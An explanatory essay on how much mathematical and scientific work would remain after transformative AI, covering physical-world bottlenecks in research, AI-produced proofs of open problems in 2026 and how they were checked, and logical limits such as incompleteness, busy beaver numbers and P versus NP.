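# How Much Mathematical and Scientific Work Remains After Transformative AI

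## The question and the parts of research it concerns

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It could have that effect partly through science, since machines that did the work of scientists might produce new technologies much faster than people have. How much faster depends on how much of research is thinking, which a machine can do at higher speed and in many copies, and how much is waiting for physical processes such as cell division, which take just as long however intelligent the researcher is. So even if AI came to outperform every living scientist, some open questions might be answered within months and others might take decades. People who have thought about it disagree widely on the proportions.

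The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in two ways in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The short definition is AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the longer one, an AI system can qualify in several ways. It might take over the tasks behind most of the world's jobs or wages at roughly human cost, or it might itself be a technology, such as autonomous weapons, that drives the transition. It might also perform, without human help, every function of human scientists in developing another technology that drives the transition. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* contrasts this focus on effects with "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) and "superintelligence", which refer to abilities.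 This difference is easy to miss. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who met the short definition misunderstood it. Some later writing puts more weight on ability. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, for example, starts from systems that match or exceed human cognition in virtually every domain.

Asking how much research will remain requires specifying what the AI can do. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a person can do through a computer. He leaves aside whether or when this happens. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar system in more detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful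 AI" surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies that take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can use a computer to order materials, direct people and operate existing robots or laboratory equipment, though it may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

Under this premise, every model call and every simulation still takes money, time and energy, as DeBardeleben points out. The premise also doesn't include a robot at every laboratory bench, although the AI it describes could presumably help design some.

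### The steps of a research project

DeBardeleben divides scientific work into eight steps, from reading the literature to communicating a result. The steps need different resources. Reasoning is the part of research that needs only thought and existing information. Compute is the amount of computer processing available, which engineers measure in operations or machine time. Machine reasoning also uses compute, so the table lists compute separately only for steps that need much more of it. Execution has two rows because running a simulation and running an experiment have little in common.

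| Step | Main need | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature and existing evidence | Reasoning | Access to unpublished or protected records |
| Forming hypotheses | Reasoning | Little else |
| Designing experiments, observations and simulations | Reasoning | Knowledge of how the apparatus behaves |
| Writing software, models and laboratory procedures | Reasoning | Compute for testing code; bench trials for procedures |
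| Execution: simulations | Compute | Measured values to put into the model |
| Execution: experiments and observations | Contact with the physical world | Specimens, instruments, calendar time |
| Analysing results | Reasoning | Compute, for large data sets |
| Validating conclusions | Reasoning | New measurements, where the old ones leave the matter open |
| Communicating findings | Reasoning | The attention of readers |

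Most of these research steps mainly require reasoning, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the time they take. A machine good at reasoning therefore couldn't necessarily do most of the work of science. Research also runs in loops. A failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design or send researchers back to the literature for a new hypothesis, and each further pass may require more laboratory work.

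Mathematics can be done without laboratory work. An open problem is a well-posed question that nobody has answered, and in mathematics it is usually a statement that nobody has proved or disproved. When mathematicians think such a statement is probably true, they call it a conjecture. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton thinks open problems probably range in difficulty from just beyond the ability of today's mathematicians to impossible.

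A proof settles a mathematical problem, and most published proofs are informal, with gaps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line. The extra strictness catches mistakes. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, recount how the mathematician Terence Tao ran an argument from one of his own papers through Lean and found a step he had not rigorously justified. Formal proof matters for machine research because a computer can both search for a proof and check it. Burtsev and colleagues contrast this with the prototype "AI scientists" in experimental fields, which have to wait for somebody to mix reagents or culture cells.

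Outside mathematics, a researcher can investigate what a system will do by simulating it, experimenting on it or observing it. A simulation computes the system's behaviour from a mathematical model. It can be very informative, but errors in the model, the approximations or the starting values affect its output. In an experiment, the researcher sets a variable from outside the system, which is called an intervention, and records what follows. Astronomers can seldom do this, so they rely mostly on observational data, which researchers collect without intervening.

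### An example: a better battery material

DeBardeleben outlines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, and his numbers can also illustrate a search for a battery material. Suppose a team wants a new solid electrolyte, the layer through which lithium ions travel between a battery's two electrodes. It should conduct ions well and still work after a thousand charges.

AI agents begin by reading everything in print about lithium conductors. They will not find compositions that failed in the lab and were never written up. They propose ten thousand candidates based on what they read, and up to this point the work is reasoning. To rank the candidates, they simulate how easily ions move through each crystal, which takes compute. They may also train a surrogate model, a fast neural network that imitates the slow simulation, so that the first round of screening takes less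 compute. Forty candidates remain, and lab work has not yet begun.

The team picks six of the forty to synthesise. A person or robot has to weigh out the ingredients and heat them for as long as the chemistry takes, and a crystal that looked stable in the simulation may not form. The team has instrument time for only two samples. It can learn little from their measurements until it links them to calibration records and to how it processed each sample. Even then, someone may have to choose between the candidate that would teach the team most and the one that best fits an urgent need.

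The team then runs the test of a thousand charges. If one charge and one discharge take an hour each, a thousand cycles take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. With a hundred test channels, the team can test a hundred cells in parallel in the same 83 days, and more equipment would let it test more. But cycle 1,000 of any one cell cannot begin before cycle 999 has ended. The time taken by steps that must follow one another is serial time, and extra copies of the equipment or the AI do not shorten it. If the result sends the team back to change the composition, the next full test takes another 83 days.

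Clever methods could still shorten some of the testing. The team could run the cells hot to age them faster, or try to predict failure from the first hundred cycles. It would need to run some cells to failure under ordinary conditions to check whether the shortcut worked. It could then reuse the shortcut many times, so it might save a lot of time in a long programme but none in the first round.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the same point with a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, which makes it two and a half times faster. Even an infinitely fast car would still leave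 the hour in the shop. That hour is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole trip, so making the travel even faster saves little time.

### What it would mean to finish a science

Whether AI could "finish" physics or chemistry depends on what finishing means. It can mean knowing the basic laws of a field, deriving what those laws imply for the things people care about, or having technology that works. Batteries show how much these differ. Physicists have known the laws that govern the electrons and nuclei in an electrolyte for about a century, but nobody can yet calculate from those laws which composition conducts best and lasts longest. Even after a composition does well in a test cell, it takes more work to build a factory that can make it cheaply.

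The classic argument for distinguishing laws from their consequences is *More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. He was answering colleagues who thought that only applications remained once the fundamental laws were known. One leader in materials science had told a meeting that his field had few or no fundamental problems left, and seemed to equate the remaining work with "device engineering". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can start from them and rebuild the world. Large collections of particles behave in ways that a theorist would hardly guess from the behaviour of a few, and each level, from particles to chemistry to cells, needs its own concepts. In *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (*Nature Reviews Physics*, 2022), eight scientists described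 such phenomena in their own fields.

Anderson's best example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it about 30 years before anyone did. He also mentions the atomic nucleus, which physicists long pictured as a featureless little ball. They needed a better idea, but no new law, to realise that it can be shaped like a football or a plate.

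These cases show that a science can have complete laws and still have most of its work ahead of it. But the 30-year delay in explaining superconductivity after the laws were known looks like a shortage of ideas, which better reasoners, such as advanced AI, might relieve. A lack of evidence probably contributed too. Experimenters supplied clues during those years, including the 1950 finding that the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting depends on the mass of its atoms. Nobody can rerun the episode with a cleverer theorist and no new experiments, so we don't know how much of the delay came from missing ideas and how much from missing evidence.

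Consequences can in turn lead to technology. Anderson thought Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the Josephson effect, an interference effect in superconductors, without the earlier theory of superconductivity. By 1972 the effect had made electromagnetic measurements much more accurate.

In mathematics, axioms roughly correspond to basic laws, theorems to their consequences, and an algorithm that runs in a phone to technology. Mathematicians settled on the usual axioms about a century ago, and work in the subject has continued since.

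### Work that remains, and work that remains for people

A drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years will still take five years, even if machines design it, monitor it and write it up. Such a trial is remaining work, though people might have hardly any part in it other than as patients.

Conversely, human mathematicians could still have plenty to do even if mathematical progress no longer depended on their work. In another piece, Hilton imagines that machines do all productive mathematics, including building theories and explaining results to humans, while a funded community of human mathematicians carries on for love of the subject.

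People might keep some jobs that fall between these cases, either because no machine can take them over or because society will not let one. Manual work is the obvious example, for as long as robots are clumsy or scarce. DeBardeleben adds responsibility: a laboratory may let an AI system run an experiment, but some person or institution must still answer for the outcome. Burtsev and colleagues call the choice of questions one of the most distinctly human acts in research, since present systems lack the intuition and taste for it. They are describing the systems of mid-2026, and much of what they say would no longer apply if machines were superior to people. People would presumably still decide what they want to know and what they want it for. Karnofsky also left open the possibility that humans and machines together might make faster progress than machines alone, even if the machines could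 manage without help. The time these human roles would add to research could vary widely, from an afternoon spent getting a signature to months spent waiting for a committee that meets twice a year.

### The dispute

People disagree about how far machines of this kind could get by thought alone. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that thought alone solves little, because thinking cannot produce data that nobody has collected, and experiments on living things take calendar time. If Anyone Builds It argues nearly the opposite, that enough thought makes many experiments unnecessary and lets the rest run faster or in parallel. Amodei's description suggests something in between, a great acceleration limited by how fast the physical world responds. Kelly still expects AI to speed science up, and If Anyone Builds It grants that even very fast minds must sometimes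 wait for a result. They disagree about how many answers existing data already contain, and about how much good design can shorten the experiments that are still needed.

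## How many open mathematical problems AI has solved

Mathematics is the simplest place to test how much thought alone can achieve, because proofs don't require experiments. In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that had been open for decades, one at a time in the spring and, if the claims hold up, by the hundred in October. The exact number is uncertain because many of the proofs have not yet been independently checked. AI companies also rarely report how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve.

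It can even be unclear whether a problem was open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, replied that "open" in his catalogue meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

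### From May to September 2026

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon has called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

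The disproof is also among the best-checked AI results of the year. DeBardeleben cites published remarks on it by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom. A later project translated the 18-page argument into Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the translation ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Within a week of the announcement, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

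In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. Anyone with a computer algebra program can easily check an explicit counterexample.

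OpenAI followed on 1 August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which an early version of its Astra model solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. The manuscript had 249 pages, and the accompanying Lean files left no step unproved, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives this as the total for all ten, but the programmer Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

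Experts who then read the manuscript more closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had first said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Checking a proof in Lean establishes whether it is correct, but not how much of it is new.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The proof would show that some flows instead "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise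 and verify it. DeBardeleben says that as many as 10,000 agents worked on it.

This result is much more contested than the one in May. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The Lean check is also disputed. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in an October preprint that parts of the written proof do not match the Lean version. If they are right, the Lean check does not verify the written proof, but the theorem could still be true, provided that the final statement in Lean is the right one.

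### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, covering most of mathematics. It grouped them into 372 "result families", each of which can hold a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another claims that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This is far weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros all have real part 1/2, but it would still be new.

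OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, so they did not require a swarm like the one used for Navier–Stokes.

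Reports differ on how many of the results have passed a formal check. Hindustan Times (2026) gives 127 solved problems with a computer-checkable proof, which would be 34% of 372. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites OpenAI's notes in the repository, which put the share of "top-line results" with Lean versions at roughly 42%, or about 156 if each family has one top-line result. A company representative said that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The counts may partly reflect different dates, since OpenAI promised to keep adding Lean proofs, and they may also use different units. The 42% is probably the best figure because it comes from the repository itself.

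The 372 families equal about 9% of the 4,000 problems posed, but this isn't a success rate, because one family might settle two problems or only make progress on one. Some of the proofs may also be wrong, and counting only the 156 or so families with a Lean proof lowers the share to about 4%. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The model may also have solved many lesser problems whose solutions OpenAI has not released, which would make the true share higher.

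The 4,000 is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish them. Without the full list, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical problem on it was famous and hard or obscure and fairly easy. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself.

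The same caution applies to the three hours of computing, which is an average for published results only. If each of the other attempts also took three hours, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing for every family it released. That much computing still costs very little compared with human research.

### What checking has found so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

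The sign error spread because some manuscripts build on others. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, points to more such dependencies, including one family that relies on another unverified family. It also lists headline proofs that still need independent checking. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

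A result can hold even if its original proof contains errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) reports that an AI proof checker called OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including one on unit distances, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Sutherland expects most of the October manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

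Ordinary AI review seems to be a weak substitute for this kind of check. In another case in the *Notes*, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to prove a conjecture that two ways of constructing a basis (a set of building blocks for an algebraic structure) give the same result. OSVerify found a major error in the first version. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof again.

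By late November, more than half of the October proofs still had no Lean verification, according to Infobae, so their acceptance depends on people reading them.

### A test with a known denominator

Epoch AI and Bloom built a test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), that avoids most of these problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from his catalogue, all open as of August 2026, that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A person's solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help or internet access. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A separate program checks that the system has proved exactly the stated conjecture and has not assumed the answer.

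A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models tested solved none. At $300 an attempt, that is roughly $10,000 per solved problem.

They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which raised its total to five of the 68. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. In the table, colouring a network means giving any two linked nodes different colours.

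| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every selection from n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is almost two-colourable, however strict the meaning of "almost"? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
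| 126 | Must the number of primes that divide the pairwise sums of n whole numbers outgrow log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree (a network without loops) of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the most links that n nodes can have while avoiding some two-colourable pattern grow like n to any rational power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

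Problem 1, probably the oldest of the open Erdős problems, dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if no two different selections from the set have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. With the first n powers of two, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had since found sets in which it is only about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not be made arbitrarily small, but Astra's construction does so for large enough n.

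The test could easily understate what Astra can do, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean. The model that produced the unit distance disproof would have had no realistic chance of doing so on a $300 budget if it had also had to write a million lines of code. The test also covers only the kinds of mathematics that Erdős and Bloom like. Three of the five solved problems are in graph theory, the study of networks, a field that has proved especially well suited to machine proofs.

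Other tests have given very different rates, depending on how hard the problems were. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, without selecting them for interest, and resolved nine, or under 3%. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems tried ten problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a proof that passed expert review. These were presumably much easier than Bloom's problems, since somebody had already found a short proof of each.

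### Records in the degree–diameter table

Machines have also improved answers in another public record without necessarily settling any of the problems. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which no node has more than a given number of links (the degree) and no two nodes are more than a given number of steps apart (the diameter). With at most three links per node and at most two steps between nodes, the largest network has ten nodes. For most larger combinations nobody knows the answer, so a public table lists the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations.

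DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table between the start of 2026 and 7 October. They affected 80 of the 126 entries (63%), so some entries changed several times. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but he warns that the update log is incomplete for earlier years and that the timing does not establish that AI caused the increase.

A new record also leaves the problem open, because it shows that a network of a certain size exists but not whether a larger one does. Machines are well suited to this kind of work because a computer can score each candidate immediately and use the result in the next round. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. This did not require a proof that 48 was the minimum.

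### How fast the stock is shrinking

Nobody keeps a complete list of open problems in mathematics, so the share that AI has solved is unknown. Bloom's catalogue is the closest to one for the subjects it covers. At the start of September, it contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

His list of 68 is better for measuring change because he fixed it before the solutions arrived. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, a quarter of the list in about two months. The 17 include Astra's five, and many of the others came from OpenAI's October release. The list shrank much faster than the 3% score would suggest, but the count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts. A well-known list may also have attracted more effort than most open problems get.

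If AI solved a quarter of the remaining problems every two months, only about a tenth of the list would be left after 16 months. Readers might reasonably give this projection little weight, since much of the drop came from a single release and the problems solved first are presumably the easier ones.

But repeated failure by one model is a poor guide to which problems are out of reach. Astra made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the conjectures and solved none. By the end of October, others had solved 12 conjectures that Astra had not. At least five of those 12 must have been among the 56, because Astra failed to solve only seven conjectures outside that group.

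The October release may have reduced the number of open problems by less than its size suggests. If the model did pose some of its own questions, answering them did not reduce the number of problems that were already open. New proofs also tend to raise new questions, so the total falls only while problems are solved faster than new ones appear.

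## Why mathematics does not run out

In the 1930s, logicians proved that no single method can settle every mathematical question in the way that one formula solves every quadratic equation. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for a method of this kind in the 1920s. Logicians also showed that some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, and most computer scientists suspect that even short proofs can take an enormous amount of computation to find. These limits apply to any person or machine whose reasoning a computer could imitate, however clever it is. It is less clear how much they matter for the problems people want solved.

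### Questions that no fixed method can answer

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any set of axioms that is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For every such set, there is a statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from it. Adding that statement as a new axiom settles it, but the enlarged set leaves another one unsettled. Gödel also showed that nobody can prove such axioms consistent using only the axioms themselves.

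An easier argument for the same conclusion uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own code, and then does the opposite. If D read its own code, it would stop exactly if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

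Incompleteness follows because no computer can solve the halting problem. If a set of true axioms could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does, a computer could solve the problem by running any given program while generating proofs from the axioms one by one. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. Some programs therefore run forever without there being any proof of it from those axioms.

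Many familiar mathematical questions can be restated as questions about whether a particular program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test these even numbers in turn and halt at the first exception, so the conjecture is true exactly if the program never halts.

### The busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver numbers show how soon these difficulties begin. A Turing machine is a simple computer that has a fixed number of states and reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and eventually stops.

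S(n) is a definite number for every n, because there are only finitely many n-state machines. But no program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. It could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if the machine was still running, it would never stop.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Tibor Radó, who invented the numbers, wrote in 1963 that the fourth looked "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870.

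There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in ways that don't matter, so the proof needed to consider only 181,385,789. Volunteers, most of them without an academic post, wrote programs that each recognise a large family of machines that never stop. None of these programs worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step. The proof is written in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

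Nobody knows S(6). An anonymous contributor called mxdys proved in June 2025 that it exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. Here 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10 to the power 10, a tower of three tens. The new bound is a tower of tens whose height is another such tower, whose height is a tower of about eight tens. To prove that the machine that produces this number stops, researchers had to find rules that skip over vast stretches of its run.

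To find S(6), researchers must determine whether each remaining six-state machine stops. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) reported 1,314 undecided machines in January 2026, counting equivalent machines once. A later version reported that the number had fallen to 608 by 30 October and that AI systems had helped with many of the recent cases.

One machine that remains is called Antihydra. Start with 8 and repeatedly increase the number by half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops exactly if the odd numbers in this sequence at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly never stops. But nobody can prove it, and the question resembles the Collatz problem, which has been open since the 1930s. (That problem asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling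 odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1.)

Antihydra may just need a new idea, but the usual axioms can't settle whether some larger machines stop. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from a set of axioms called ZF. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine that works through every possible proof from ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove this from ZF. So nobody can prove the value of S(215) from ZF either.

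The smallest known machine of this kind had 7,910 states in May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. The record fell from 432 to 215 within eleven days in October 2026, and several of the people responsible used ChatGPT or Claude. AI helped to show that a limit on proof begins at fewer states than anyone had demonstrated, and it could begin at as few as six. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had conjectured that it begins at 20 or fewer, but after the new bound on S(6), he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess.

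Stronger axioms can settle whether the 215-state machine halts. Assuming that ZF is consistent would be enough, and most mathematicians already believe it is. But mathematicians need a reason to trust each new axiom, and for every stronger system of axioms there is another machine whose halting it cannot settle. The wiki lists a 493-state machine for ZF plus the axiom of choice and an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

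### Theorems with very long proofs

Even a statement that has a proof may be out of reach because the proof is too long. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof from ZF with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and ZF would have proved a falsehood. So if ZF proves no falsehoods, the sentence is true. It also has a proof from ZF, because checking every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and finding that none of them proves it would itself be a proof. But every proof of it from ZF needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

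For any computable function f(n), even one that grows far faster than 10ⁿ, some theorem with n symbols has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. Otherwise, a computer could find out whether any statement was a theorem by checking every text up to that length. Turing proved that no machine can do this for all statements, and *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes his own statement of the result.

The self-referring sentence also suggests that adding a suitable axiom can make a long proof short. The argument above proved the sentence in a few lines by assuming that ZF never leads to a falsehood, which no one can prove from ZF.

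Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem generalizes this. It compares a formal theory of arithmetic with a stronger one that can also refer to sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements have a shortest proof of some length k in the stronger theory and a shortest proof longer than f(k) in the weaker one.

A reasoner that faces a hopelessly long proof might therefore do better to look for stronger axioms than to think faster. Mathematicians do something similar, on a smaller scale, when they introduce a definition that turns a long calculation into a short argument. But the speed-up theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the right axioms or knowing that they are safe. The stronger theory also has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous.

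### The cost of finding a proof

A short proof can still be hard to find. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts 100 symbols long. A computer can check almost instantly whether any one of them is a valid proof, but it could never check them all.

Whether there is always a much faster way is essentially the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists think they are not.

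An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. One such problem is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, where n counts towards the size of the input. It is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed proof. It is among the hardest because other problems in NP translate into it. For example, if a timetable without clashes exists, the timetable and a check of each class form a short proof that one exists.

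Gödel had asked about this in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956, which resurfaced in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that the letter can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, which Stephen Cook stated precisely in 1971.

In a letter reprinted in English in *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006), Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length n. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best such machine needs in the worst case, and wanted to know how fast φ(n) grows. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the halting problem is unsolvable. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would make no sense.

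Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n), the number of steps a machine needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of length n, grows only as fast as n or n². He knew of no argument that it had to grow faster than n, and mathematicians had found equally large savings over trial and error in other problems. He also wondered how hard it was to tell whether a number is prime. In 2002 three computer scientists in India proved that this can be done in polynomial time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for finding proofs.

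If P and NP are different, no machine can do what Gödel described for all formulas. If they are the same, the consequences depend on how many steps the method takes to search for proofs n symbols long. If it takes n² steps, it could search for proofs a million symbols long in about 10¹² steps, which an ordinary computer can perform in well under an hour. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. Neither method would help with statements that have no proof or only enormous ones.

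### An example: the Ramsey number R(5,5)

Some of these difficulties already appear in a question about a party. Any two guests either know each other or are strangers. The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest number of guests for which there must be five who all know each other or five who are all strangers to each other. R(3,3), the equivalent number for groups of three, is 6. Nobody knows R(5,5), but it lies between 43 and 46, according to Radziszowski's *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994), a survey he last revised in April 2026.

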